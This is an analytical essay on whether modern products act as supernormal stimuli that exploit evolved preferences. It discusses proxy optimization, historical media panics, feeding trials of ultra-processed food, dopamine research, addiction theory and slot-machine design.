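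Natural selection favoured sexual desire because it led to children. Contraception allows the pleasure without the children, so it is as clear a case of decoupling as an artificial sweetener. If harm meant lower reproductive success, the contraceptive pill would be one of the most harmful products ever sold. Yet most people who use it want this effect. It lets them choose when to have children, and it helps some of them avoid dangerous pregnancies. The evolutionary origin of sexual desire doesn't give anyone a reason to have more children.

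Music raises the same question without such an obvious loss of fitness. The psychologist Steven Pinker called it "auditory cheesecake", meaning that it pleases mental faculties that evolved for other purposes. Other researchers think that music evolved because it strengthened groups or soothed infants. But even if Pinker is right, few people would conclude that they should listen to less music. *An Attempt to Explain Visual Aesthetic Appreciation* (2022) similarly argues that artists exaggerate the sights that people evolved to find rewarding, and that time spent on art need not help anyone survive or reproduce.

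Dubourg and Baumard defend fiction on different grounds. They accept that stories are full of superstimuli, but they think storytellers use these to win attention, which helps the storytellers achieve other evolved goals, and that audiences benefit too. In their view, researchers should call a behaviour a mismatch only when every other explanation has failed, as perhaps with injected heroin. Calling fiction a mismatch sooner, they argue, means assuming that readers cannot tell they are wasting their time on imaginary people. But they still measure benefit by fitness. Someone who values novels for their own sake can think them worth reading even if readers have fewer descendants as a result.

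Those who warn about superstimuli can drop fitness as the standard and judge harm by people's considered aims, the ones they would keep after learning the relevant facts and thinking them over. Contraception and music usually pass this test, while a game that leads a player to lose his job usually fails it. But selection did not favour preferences because they made people happy, so an evolved preference may have been bad for people's happiness even in its ancestral environment. A mismatch with modern conditions is then only one possible reason why it fails people now.

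In *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, the philosopher Sven Neth examines what goes wrong once the goal is fixed. He begins with C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value capture, in which a simple measure replaces a richer value, as when someone who cares about health starts to care about a step count instead. Neth agrees that something goes wrong here, but since such measures, or proxies, are also useful, he asks when maximizing one leads to bad results.

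His model, which he takes from the computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, makes true value depend on several features and the proxy on only some of them. Resources are limited, so having more of one feature eventually means having less of another. In one example the features are happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*. True value is *x* + *y*, neither feature can fall below 0, and the possible states satisfy

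2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The proxy counts only happiness. If someone starts with 3 of each and keeps increasing happiness, this is one possible path:

| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Happiness rises at first without any loss of beauty, because some resources are unused. After that, every gain in happiness reduces beauty, and the last small gains reduce it the most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, in their model, whenever the process settles where the proxy is highest, every feature the proxy leaves out falls to its lowest possible value.

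This does not always make things worse. Someone who starts with 2 of each has a true value of 4 and also ends at 4.25, a slight improvement. Neth therefore adds a condition, Actual Balance, which requires that some feature the proxy omits starts above its minimum, and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. When this holds, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing.

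Many lives probably meet the condition. Someone with friends, for example, may be better off than they could be with no friends, whatever they gained in exchange. If that person pursued only the pleasure of a game, and time with friends always competed with it, they would end up worse off. Real people rarely pursue one pleasure so completely, since they also get hungry, tired and lonely. Neth stresses that the result holds only in the long run and doesn't show how soon the decline begins. He suggests stopping when things get worse, but notes that the effects may be delayed or have other causes.

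Neth takes the true goal as given in his model and allows it to represent moral, aesthetic or personal value. Contraception is a failure if the goal is reproduction, but it may be a great success if the goal is the user's well-being. The mathematics provides no way to choose between these goals, so critics are right that anyone who says a preference has failed must specify the goal.

Considered aims are not a perfect standard either, because products can change them. After years of counting steps, a person may sincerely care about the count, even after thinking it over. Someone who has spent years with an AI companion may conclude that human friendship is overrated. Ainslie's test would not detect a problem, because the preference lasts. Researchers could ask people about their aims before they start using a product and again later, but a change in their answers might mean either that the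 product had distorted their judgement or that they had learned something.

The same product can also serve one person's aims and frustrate another's. To show harm across a society, researchers would have to estimate how many people the product leaves worse off by their own standards, and by how much.

### Earlier alarms about new media

Americans owned 17 million radios in 1932 and 44 million in 1940. A parenting expert complained in 1935 that no lock could keep radio out of the home. In 1941 the American pediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, and she compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben compares this alarm with recent fears about smartphones and social media. She notes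 that many parents today would be delighted if their children listened to radio plays.

Critics in the 18th century worried about "reading mania" among novel readers. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for childhood maladjustment. Restrictions on comics followed, but adolescent aggression remained a problem. Orben describes a cycle in which the public becomes alarmed and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from nothing because they have no general theory to carry over from the previous technology. Before they finish, a newer technology attracts the public's attention and the cycle begins again.

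In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, Patrick Grady applies the idea of a tech panic to AI systems that produce text, images and music. He wrote it for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation. He argues that exaggerated fears have crowded out reasonable discussion, and that policymakers should hold off on new laws aimed at generative AI until the hysteria fades.

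The history does show that public alarm is poor evidence of harm. Suppose that one in ten new media is seriously harmful, and that people become alarmed about all the harmful ones and 95 per cent of the harmless ones. An alarm would then raise the probability of harm only from 10 per cent to about 10.5 per cent. But it would not lower that probability, so an alarm's resemblance to earlier ones is not a reason to think a product is safe.

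It is also unclear how many of the earlier alarms were false. In Orben's account, evidence did not settle them, and people moved on to a newer technology. Parents' amusement at old fears about radio shows that they have got used to radio, not that it did no harm. A list of media panics also leaves out cigarettes, whose early critics were right. And even if novels, radio, comics, television and video games were all harmless, five cases are not many. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet, would still give the next medium a one in seven chance of being harmful, assuming that the cases are alike and that nothing else is known about them.

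AI may differ from radio in ways that matter, since a chatbot responds to each user while a radio station sends everyone the same programme. Orben warns, however, that new technologies usually have more in common with older ones than people suppose. She advises researchers to study a specific use that sets the technology apart, rather than the technology as a whole. She also advises them to specify the population, the period and the size of the effect, and to consider whether cause and effect might be reversed. A study of AI companions that followed this advice might test whether a companion that adapts to its user makes lonely people lonelier over a year, and whether being lonelier leads people to use companions more.

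Orben still suggests that experts recommend policies early, on incomplete evidence, while other researchers keep checking the results so that governments can correct their mistakes. She expects that someone will eventually invent a seriously harmful technology, if nobody has already. By the time the harm is clear, she warns, people may depend on the technology so heavily that controlling it is slow and expensive. But she considers it extreme to restrict every technology until its makers prove it harmless.

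## Whether sweetness and ultra-processed food show a failed proxy

The taste for sugar is the usual example of an evolved preference that now does harm. It is easier to test than most such preferences because researchers can weigh what people eat and give the same person two different diets.

### What sweetness signalled

People detect sweetness with a receptor on the tongue made of two proteins, T1R2 and T1R3. The receptor responds to aspartame and other sweeteners as well as to sugars, but for most of human history sweetness was a reliable sign of sugar, because almost anything sweet that people could find in quantity contained it.

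Newborn babies like sweetness. In experiments in the 1970s, babies hours old sucked and relaxed their faces when researchers put sugar water on their tongues, and grimaced at bitter liquids. Some had not yet been fed, so they could not have learned the preference from milk. The preference suits an infant, since breast milk contains about 7 per cent lactose, a mildly sweet sugar.

Other animals' tastes also fit their diets. Cats, which live on meat, have a defective gene for T1R2 and show no interest in sugar. Hummingbirds descend from birds that had lost this gene, but their receptor for savoury tastes evolved to respond to the sugar in nectar. These comparisons require no guesses about Stone Age life, but they do not show whether the human preference for sweetness has an upper limit or whether modern foods exceed it.

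### Honey, fat and ice cream

People were probably eating intensely sweet food, in the form of honey, long before anyone farmed. Honey is about 80 per cent sugar by weight, whereas cola is about 11 per cent. Foragers such as the Hadza of northern Tanzania collect a great deal of honey in season.

A common reply is that wild foods seldom combine a lot of sugar with a lot of fat, as ice cream does. But anyone with honey and animal fat could have made a much richer mixture, as typical values for 100 grams show:

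| Food | Sugar | Fat | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla ice cream | 21 g | 11 g | 207 kcal |
| Honey | 82 g | 0 g | 304 kcal |
| Half honey, half rendered animal fat | 41 g | 50 g | about 600 kcal |

The mixture has twice as much sugar as ice cream and more than four times as much fat, yet most people would presumably choose the ice cream. If so, the appeal of ice cream does not simply rise with its sugar and fat. It may depend on coldness, smoothness or flavouring, and one of these could still be a supernormal stimulus.

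The availability of sweet food has changed more than its maximum sweetness. A forager who wants honey has to find a nest, often climb to it, and put up with stings, while a shopper can buy sugar cheaply on any day of the year.

Whole diets have changed too. Ultra-processed foods are industrial formulations made largely from refined ingredients and additives. They are group 4 of the Nova classification, which sorts foods by the extent and purpose of their processing. Oosterlinck and Segers (2026), in *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods*, compare estimates of energy density, or calories per gram of food. Excluding drinks, they give about 1.35 kcal per gram for the diet of the late Stone Age, 1.85 for the American diet in 1995 and 2 for ultra-processed foods. Fibre intake fell from an estimated 45 grams a day to about 20 in the United States of the 1970s. The Stone Age figures are reconstructions,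 and real diets must have varied greatly from place to place.

Honey has about 3 kcal per gram and nuts about 6, so an ultra-processed food of average density is well within the range of single foods that ancestral people ate. A whole diet at 2 kcal per gram is more likely to be new. Oosterlinck and Segers reach a similar conclusion after considering nine properties, including palatability, eating speed, price and shelf life. They found no threshold on any property that separates ultra-processed foods from other foods. Ultra-processed foods score higher on average and combine more of the properties, so Oosterlinck and Segers regard them as an extension of a long history of cooking and processing.

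### Rats, saccharin and cocaine

*Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (Lenoir, Serre and colleagues, 2007) seems to show that sweetness can override an animal's other interests. The researchers gave rats two levers. One delivered cocaine into a vein, and the other gave the rat 20 seconds at a spout of water sweetened with saccharin. Each day the rats tried each lever twice and then made eight choices, ten minutes apart. They had plenty of food and water in their home cages. The group favoured saccharin from the second day, and 94 per cent of the rats came to prefer it.

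Lenoir and colleagues tested several simpler explanations. Rats preferred cocaine to plain water, so thirst did not explain their choice of saccharin. They still chose saccharin when the cocaine dose was six times as large, and when the saccharin was delayed by up to 18 seconds. Eleven other rats first had access to cocaine for six hours a day over about three weeks, and more than tripled their daily intake. Once they could choose saccharin, they soon preferred it as well.

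Lenoir and colleagues suggest that very sweet drinks may act as supernormal stimuli, because sweet receptors evolved where sugar was scarce. But they compared sweetness with a drug, not an unnaturally sweet liquid with a naturally sweet one. The sweetness was not extreme either. Rats showed the same preference for a 4 per cent solution of sucrose (table sugar), which the researchers had chosen to match the saccharin. That is less than half the concentration of sugar in cola, and less than in the juice of many ripe fruits.

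The result does not show that sweetness is more addictive than cocaine either. In 2018 Marco Venniro and colleagues found that rats also chose contact with another rat over heroin or methamphetamine, though social contact is not usually considered a supernormal stimulus. A choice between two rewards shows which one an animal prefers under those conditions, not whether it can stop taking either.

Lenoir and colleagues also acknowledge conflicting results from monkeys. In earlier studies, most monkeys preferred high doses of cocaine to food, even when they lost a lot of weight. Most of that food was not very sweet, but in one study all the monkeys preferred the highest dose of cocaine to a one-gram sugar pellet. A sweet drink may be more rewarding than a dry pellet, or primates may be more susceptible to cocaine than rats are. If the second explanation is right, the rat experiment is a poor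 guide to people.

### Sweetness without sugar

The rats liked saccharin about as much as sucrose, but this is weak evidence of decoupling, in which a cue works without the benefit it used to signal, because the rats had almost no opportunity to learn that one liquid contained energy and the other did not. A rat could drink at most 0.3 millilitres at a time, which in the sucrose solution contains about 12 milligrams of sugar, or 0.05 kcal. Even a rat that took the sweet reward every time would get only about half a kilocalorie a day from it. In other experiments, rats have learned to prefer a flavour that accompanied sugar delivered straight to the stomach, so they can evidently detect the energy when there is enough of it.

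Decoupling sweetness from energy would harm people who buy diet drinks to avoid calories if, for example, it made them hungrier and they ate more later. In the trials covered by the World Health Organization's 2022 review, people who used sweeteners lost about 0.7 kilograms more than those who did not, mainly when the sweeteners replaced sugar. In long-term observational studies, people who used more sweeteners tended to weigh more, but some may have switched to diet drinks because they were already gaining weight. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* (O'Neill, 2026) describes the evidence on sweeteners and metabolism as mixed and dependent on context.

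So sweeteners are a clear case of decoupling but a weak case of harm.

### Hall's trial

*Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) reports the first randomized trial to test whether ultra-processed food makes people eat more. Twenty adults lived on a hospital ward for four weeks, spending two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. The researchers offered each person twice the energy they needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they liked. The meals on the two diets contained similar amounts of energy, sugar, fat, fibre and salt.

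People ate 508 kcal more per day on the ultra-processed diet. Over two weeks on each diet, they gained 0.9 kilograms on the ultra-processed one and lost 0.9 kilograms on the other diet. The extra calories came from carbohydrate and fat, while protein intake hardly changed.

The participants rated the ultra-processed meals 4.8 points higher for pleasantness on a 100-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the trial had only 20 people, so a true difference of about 11 points is also possible.

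Hall and colleagues suggest several other explanations. People ate the ultra-processed meals faster, perhaps because soft food needs less chewing. The solid food was about 85 per cent more energy-dense. The researchers had matched overall density by dissolving fibre in drinks, which do little to make people feel full. The ultra-processed diet also had slightly less protein, so people who kept eating until they had enough protein would have taken in more calories. Hall and colleagues calculate that the protein gap could explain at most about half of the difference in calorie intake. In a German trial that O'Neill describes, raising the protein in an ultra-processed diet from 13 to 30 per cent of energy reduced intake by only 196 kcal a day, and people still overate.

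A less well-known result comes from the one day a week that each participant spent in a sealed chamber that measured their energy use. The researchers served different menus on those days than on other days, and intake was almost identical on the two diets, at 2,651 and 2,627 kcal. Hall and colleagues do not explain why. The large difference on other days may depend partly on which meals the researchers happened to choose.

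The gap also narrowed during the trial. Intake fell by about 25 kcal each day on the ultra-processed diet, compared with 8 kcal on the unprocessed diet. If both trends had continued at the same rate, the gap would have closed after about five weeks. Two weeks is too short to tell whether it would have.

*Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence* objects that the two diets differed in much more than processing, since ravioli, for example, was compared with baked cod. It also discusses a very small Japanese trial in which nine men ate 814 kcal a day more on an ultra-processed diet. The planned diets in that trial also differed in fibre, containing 43 and 77 grams. *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake* counts nine published trials and argues that combining them statistically would have little value because many had serious flaws, including short duration,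 high dropout rates and poor control of how good the food tasted.

### Diets that follow the guidelines

The UK's UPDATE trial, published in 2025 as *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, lasted longer and took place in more ordinary conditions. Researchers gave 55 adults in England two diets for eight weeks each, in random order. All were overweight or obese and normally got at least half their calories from ultra-processed food. Both diets followed the government's healthy eating guide, and people could eat as much as they wanted.

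Participants lost weight on both diets, 2.06 per cent of their body weight on the minimally processed one and 1.05 per cent on the ultra-processed one. So an ultra-processed diet doesn't always cause weight gain, at least in people who were probably eating worse food before. But processing, or something that goes with it, still affected how much weight they had lost after eight weeks.

In an interview with Liebman for the magazine *Nutrition Action*, Hall said that people lost an average of about four pounds on the minimally processed diet and two on the ultra-processed one. By the rough rule that a pound of body fat stores 3,500 kcal, the difference is about 125 kcal a day, a quarter of the effect on the hospital ward. Hall also notes that the minimally processed diet had fewer calories per gram, so even this smaller difference may have little to do with additives or factory methods.

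### Speed and density

To find out what does matter, Forde, Heuven and colleagues at Wageningen in the Netherlands compared two diets, both about 95 per cent ultra-processed (*Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, 2025). For two weeks they gave 41 adults soft foods that people tend to eat quickly, and for another two weeks they gave them foods with textures that slow eating. They used a cover story to hide the purpose of the trial.

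People ate 369 fewer kcal a day on the slow diet, and 37 of the 41 reduced their intake by at least 80 kcal. They liked the two diets equally, felt about equally full after meals, and did not make up the missing calories over the two weeks. They lost 0.43 kilograms of fat on the slow diet, but their weight did not differ between diets.

The diets were imperfectly matched for fat and sugar. Fat supplied 22 per cent of the energy in the slow diet and 33 per cent in the fast one, and people ate 89 grams of sugar a day on the slow diet and 130 on the fast one. Adjusting for the fat served left a difference of about 310 kcal, but the sugar could have contributed to it. A smaller Singapore experiment in O'Neill's review supports the idea that texture matters. Fifty people were served four lunches, each either soft or hard and either ultra-processed or minimally processed. They ate 21 to 26 per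 cent less of the hard meals, whether or not the food was ultra-processed.

A second NIH trial tests two other explanations, energy density and hyper-palatability. Hyper-palatable food exceeds set thresholds for a pair of ingredients. For example, a food qualifies if fat and sugar each supply more than 20 per cent of its energy, or if fat supplies more than 25 per cent and at least 0.3 per cent of its weight is sodium. Hall, in *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods*, gives the composition of the meals on the trial's four diets, each of which participants ate for a week:

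| Diet | Energy from ultra-processed food | Energy from hyper-palatable food | Energy density without drinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | 0% | 53% | 0.99 kcal/g |
| Ultra-processed, dense and hyper-palatable | 88% | 74% | 1.95 kcal/g |
| Ultra-processed, dense only | 80% | 56% | 1.90 kcal/g |
| Ultra-processed, neither | 81% | 55% | 1.01 kcal/g |

The available results are interim, from 18 of a planned 36 participants. People ate about 1,000 kcal a day more on the energy-dense, hyper-palatable diet than on the minimally processed one. Hall told Liebman that they did not overeat on the ultra-processed diet that was low in both properties, although it contained many additives. They did overeat on the diet that was energy-dense but not hyper-palatable, though perhaps by less. The trial has since finished, with 66 people enrolled, but O'Neill's June 2026 table of selected trials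 does not include it. The full results could change these figures considerably.

If the interim pattern holds, energy density will look more important than hyper-palatability. But the trial varied density more than hyper-palatability. The dense diets had almost twice the energy density of the others, while the share of hyper-palatable food rose only from about 55 to 74 per cent. Even the minimally processed diet was more than half hyper-palatable by this definition, so the trial cannot show what would happen if people ate very little hyper-palatable food.

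Together, the Dutch and American trials suggest that people can overeat for at least two reasons. Eating speed changed intake in the Dutch trial even though density was the same, but the interim NIH results showed a large difference in intake without a significant difference in eating speed.

### Whether the food changes appetite

Both effects occur while people are eating the food in question. A stronger claim is that ultra-processed food damages appetite control, so that people keep overeating when they switch to other food.

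*The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* (2025) reports a trial of this kind in 27 people aged 18 to 25, who spent two weeks on a diet that was 81 per cent ultra-processed and two weeks on one with no ultra-processed food. The researchers controlled how much they ate during each diet, then offered them a buffet with both kinds of food. Overall, the previous diet made no difference to how much they ate at the buffet or what they chose. Those aged 18 to 21 ate more after the ultra-processed diet, but this result came from an exploratory analysis of part of a small group and would need to be replicated.

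The Wageningen researchers gave 32 of the participants the same meal of rice porridge and chocolate milk before the trial and near the end of each diet, to look for changes in the hormones that affect hunger and fullness (van Bruinessen, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Satiety responsiveness following dietary exposure to ultra-processed foods*). The participants' hormone responses did not change, and they reported only very slightly more hunger and less fullness after the ultra-processed diets. Two weeks of such food apparently had little effect on appetite regulation, although years of it might have effects that no short trial could detect.

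### Nutritional intelligence

A reanalysis of Hall's first trial suggests that people's preferences still worked to some extent. In *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues (2025) looked at which parts of each meal people ate. On the unprocessed diet, all 20 participants ate a greater weight of solid food, 57 per cent more on average, but fewer calories. They left pasta, steak and cream on their plates and ate large helpings of fruit and vegetables.

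This makes it possible to estimate how well people adjusted to energy density. The average unprocessed meal weighed 666 grams and supplied 719 kcal. The same weight of the ultra-processed food would have supplied about 1,300 kcal, but people ate only 424 grams, or 830 kcal. Their appetite therefore adjusted for about four-fifths of the difference in density, but the remaining fifth still came to 330 kcal a day.

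Brunstrom and colleagues think that people were seeking vitamins and minerals as well as energy. In the unprocessed diet, low-calorie fruit and vegetables, such as carrots and spinach, were a major source of these nutrients. To get enough, people had to fill up on bulky food, which left less room for energy-dense food. In the ultra-processed diet, the same nutrients came in energy-dense foods, partly because manufacturers had fortified them. The richest sources of vitamin A in those meals were French toast sticks and pancakes. A preference for nutritious food would then limit calorie intake only on the unprocessed diet.

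They also found that people tended to combine carbohydrate with fat. They scored each food and meal with a blend index

B = 1 − |2x − 1|

where *x* is carbohydrate's share of the energy from carbohydrate and fat. A meal with equal energy from each scores 1, one with an 80:20 split scores 0.4, and one with only fat or only carbohydrate scores 0. People put together meals that were more evenly blended than the separate foods, and they ate more calories when the blend was more even. Ultra-processed lunches scored 0.82 on average and unprocessed ones 0.74. The ultra-processed foods were already well blended, so people had less mixing to do.

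A model that used the blend index, the share of energy from low-density foods and the type of meal accounted for 289 of the 330 kcal. Brunstrom and colleagues fitted the model to those same meals, so this is weaker evidence than if it had predicted new meals. Low-density food also lowers the calories in a meal of a given weight almost by definition.

The original trial was not designed to test nutritional intelligence, and Brunstrom and colleagues accept that their results give no direct evidence of how it would work. People may have eaten the blueberries because they liked them, not because they lacked a vitamin. A better test would add vitamins and minerals to the energy-dense foods in an unprocessed diet without changing their taste. If Brunstrom and colleagues are right, people should gradually eat fewer vegetables and more calories, whereas the additions should make no difference if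 people simply like fruit and vegetables.

Even without the vitamin hypothesis, the reanalysis is evidence that evolved or learned preferences can guide people fairly well when they have a choice of unprocessed foods. Participants eating these foods lost weight, although they were offered twice as much food as they needed and nobody told them to diet.

### Dopamine and food addiction

Some researchers argue instead that food rich in fat and sugar causes a surge of dopamine in the brain, as addictive drugs do, and that this makes people lose control over how much they eat.

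Darcey, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable*, tested part of this argument in 50 healthy adults, some lean and some very obese. The researchers injected a radioactive tracer that attaches to the same receptors as dopamine. When the brain releases more dopamine, less of the tracer can attach, and a scanner can measure the drop. Each person had one scan after fasting overnight and another that began half an hour after they started drinking a 418 kcal milkshake.

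The average reading was 2.9 both times. Individual responses varied widely and were not significantly related to body mass index or body fat. Stimulant drugs typically reduce the reading by 10 to 20 per cent, so the milkshake did not produce a comparable surge.

A smaller surge could still have occurred. Nicotine reduces the reading by only about 5 per cent, which is close to the ordinary variation between repeated scans, and some studies of nicotine have found no effect. Since nicotine is highly addictive, the lack of a large dopamine response can't show that a food isn't addictive. Darcey and colleagues also excluded people with a history of disordered eating, who may be the most likely to feel addicted to food. In exploratory analyses, people whose dopamine rose more after the milkshake tended to eat more chocolate chip cookies at a later buffet, but the relationship was weak.

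Carnell, Steele and colleagues (2023) did report a response in *Milkshake Acutely Stimulates Dopamine Release in Ventral and Dorsal Striatum*. They scanned 11 women before and after a milkshake and found signs of dopamine release in three of five brain regions, but none of these results remained significant after they corrected for testing five regions. Darcey and colleagues suspect that positive findings in such small groups may be due to chance.

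The rat experiment gives another reason not to judge addictiveness by the size of a dopamine response. Lenoir and colleagues combined earlier measurements and found that cocaine raised dopamine in rats' brains far more than sweet water did, yet their own rats preferred the sweet water. A better test of food addiction, like Ainslie's, would be whether people repeatedly eat more than they had decided to and continue despite harm they recognise. Some people describe their eating this way, and Darcey and colleagues say their results do not discount such experiences. But nothing suggests that the participants in Hall's trial had to be addicted to eat 508 kcal a day more, so ordinary overeating can be explained without addiction.

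### What failed, and whether sweetness caused it

The feeding trials give the most support to overconsumption, since ultra-processed meals supplied real energy and people ate enough of them to gain weight. Brunstrom and colleagues found that both diets probably contained enough of most vitamins and minerals, which counts against calling the ultra-processed diet a cue without nourishment. However, the harm measured was mostly a small weight gain, and the trials were too short to show disease.

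The evidence for extrapolation is weaker. A supernormal food should attract people more than a natural one, but participants in Hall's trial rated the two kinds of meal about equally pleasant. This favours the possibility, conceded by De Block and Du Laing, that people overeat because of how the body controls appetite and not because they prefer richer food. But the ratings don't show which meal participants would have chosen, because the trial never let them choose between an ultra-processed lunch and an unprocessed one the way a gull chooses between two eggs.

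The failed proxy may be fullness. If people judge how much they have eaten partly by the food's weight and how long they chew it, these cues would have tracked energy fairly well when most food was bulky and fibrous. Soft, dense food would then supply more energy before people felt full. The trials of texture and density fit this explanation, but they do not show which signals people use.

Exploitation is plausible, but the feeding trials cannot establish it because they did not examine how companies designed the products. Companies do search for foods that sell. Oosterlinck and Segers report that American manufacturers introduced about 1,600 new lines of salty snacks between 2002 and 2009. Sales also depend on price, and by their figures, ultra-processed food costs at most about half as much per calorie as unprocessed food. Participants in the trials ate for free, so the results show that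 people overeat such food when it is in front of them but do not explain why people buy it.

Sweetness is unlikely to be the main cause. In Hall's first trial, people ate 93 grams of sugar a day on the ultra-processed diet and 97 on the unprocessed one. That was about 13 per cent of their calories on the diet that made them gain weight and about 16 per cent on the one that made them lose it. The meals in the four-diet trial all had nearly the same amount of sugar per calorie, yet intake differed by about 1,000 kcal a day in the interim results.

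The taste for sweetness may still affect which foods people choose. Among the larger items in Hall's meals, the ones people finished most completely were blueberries on the unprocessed diet (99 per cent eaten) and French toast sticks on the ultra-processed diet (93 per cent). If sweetness was part of the appeal of both, the same preference led people to eat a bulky fruit on one diet and a dense, soft food on the other.

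Sugary drinks may be an exception, because people can swallow a lot of sugar quickly and drinks do little to fill them up. O'Neill attributes the health risks of added sugar mainly to excess energy, particularly from such drinks, rather than to any special effect of fructose. None of the whole-diet trials isolated sugary drinks, so they don't show how much sweet taste contributes when the sugar is in a drink.

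## Whether the pattern holds for drugs, gambling machines, pornography and social media

To count as supernormal stimuli, heroin, slot machines, pornography and social media have to meet the same test as a giant egg or a beer bottle. They must provoke a stronger response than the natural good, lead to neglect of it, and cause harm as a result. Heroin and slot machines may seem better examples than cake because ultra-processed food supplies energy, while they supply nothing that people evolved to need. Writers often add pornography and social media as further examples.

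### Drugs

In *Psychoactive drug use in evolutionary perspective* (1997), the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse and the neuroscientist Kent Berridge argue that pure drugs and direct ways of taking them, such as injection, are new in evolutionary terms. Pleasure normally depends on information about the world, as when a hungry person tastes ripe fruit. Drugs bypass the systems that process this information and act directly on the brain mechanisms that control emotion and behaviour. A drug that produces pleasure falsely signals that something useful for survival or reproduction has happened. Drugs that block bad feelings can weaken useful defences such as anxiety, although Nesse and Berridge think people can often use them safely.

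Drugs work differently from exaggerated cues. A red rod affects a gull chick only through its eyes, and the chick pecks at it because it shares features with something worth pecking. Cocaine slows the removal of dopamine from the gaps between nerve cells, so a person can respond strongly to it even though it doesn't resemble food, company or anything else they are looking for. Generalization gradients cannot explain this effect, because there is no natural range of cocaine for a modern dose to exceed. Saccharin is closer to the rod because it acts through taste. Drug use resembles decoupling in that the user feels rewarded without benefiting, but it doesn't involve a cue.

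Sullivan and Hagen (2002), in *Psychotropic substance-seeking*, dispute the idea that drug use is simply a mismatch with a drug-free past. They argue that human ancestors lived alongside psychoactive plants for a very long time, and that seeking them out may have been useful. Their argument is more plausible for chewed coca leaves than for injected cocaine, which reaches the brain much faster and in larger doses. Nesse and Berridge's claim concerns drug use of the kind seen with injected cocaine.

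### Wanting and liking

Addicted people often say they crave a drug they no longer enjoy much. Robinson and Berridge proposed a theory in 1993 to explain this, which they review in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024). The theory distinguishes liking, the pleasure a reward gives, from wanting, the motivation to pursue a reward, especially when something associated with it appears. Wanting in this sense can be unconscious and can conflict with what a person has decided to do.

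In the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine produced pleasure. Berridge and his colleagues tested this by watching rats' faces, since rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Some rats had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions. They never ate, drank or pursued any reward of their own accord, but they still licked their lips normally when the researchers put a sweet liquid in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder, but they showed no sign of liking it more.

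Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated, intermittent drug use makes this system more reactive in vulnerable people and that the change can last for years, so wanting grows while liking stays the same or declines. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. In another experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very small dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both were worthless but pressed the cocaine button more.

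Treatment for Parkinson's disease provides evidence that doesn't depend on drug abuse. Some of the medicines stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Up to 45 per cent of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or sexual behaviour.

Other researchers, notably George Koob, think addicted people take drugs mainly to escape withdrawal and other distress. Robinson and Berridge, who are defending their own theory, reply that people often relapse months after withdrawal has ended. But they accept that distress, pleasure and social pressure explain much drug use, and that many users never become addicted.

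When researchers test a supernormal stimulus, pecks, clicks and minutes of use measure how strongly an animal or person pursues it, so they can rise without any increase in pleasure.

Most rats given the choice preferred sweet water to cocaine, so drugs do not outcompete every natural reward. Most people who try drugs do not become addicted. According to Robinson and Berridge, 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted, and under 4 per cent of patients prescribed opioids for pain develop problematic use. People who do become addicted often neglect food, work and family, and the harm can be fatal.

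### Gambling machines

A slot machine pays out after an unpredictable number of plays. In the mid-20th century the American psychologist B. F. Skinner found that pigeons rewarded on such a schedule pecked fast and steadily, and kept pecking long after the rewards stopped. Uncertainty can also make a cue more attractive. Robinson and Berridge cite experiments in which rats approached a cue more eagerly when a reward followed it half the time than when a reward followed it every time.

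An attraction to uncertain rewards may once have been useful, because an animal that keeps investigating an unreliable sign of food may learn when to trust it. A slot machine's results are random, so a player who keeps playing learns nothing that improves the odds. If this explanation is correct, slot machines exploit a preference that evolved in situations where learning could reduce the uncertainty, but nobody has shown that people's attraction to the machines has this origin.

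Machines also produce near misses, losses that look almost like wins, such as two cherries with a third just above the line. Luke Clark and colleagues tested their effect in *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry* (2009). Forty volunteers played a simplified machine with two reels of six symbols. Either the player or the computer chose a symbol on the first reel, the second reel spun, and a match won 50 pence. Each spin had a one in six chance of winning and a two in six chance of stopping one position away. Players rated these near misses as less pleasant than complete misses, but when they had chosen the symbol themselves, near misses made them want to continue more than complete misses did.

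This looks like wanting without liking, although saying that one wants to continue is weaker evidence than continuing to play. Jeffrey Pisklak and colleagues reviewed the research in 2020 and found inconclusive evidence that near misses keep people playing. They found no such effect in their own experiments with pigeons and people.

Slot machines also present some losses as wins. A player who bets a dollar, 5 cents on each of 20 lines, and wins 30 cents on one line has lost 70 cents, but the machine responds with the lights and sounds of a win. Mike Dixon and colleagues (2010), in *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines*, measured how much 40 novices sweated as they played. By this measure, these losses produced about as much arousal as real wins, and more than ordinary losses.

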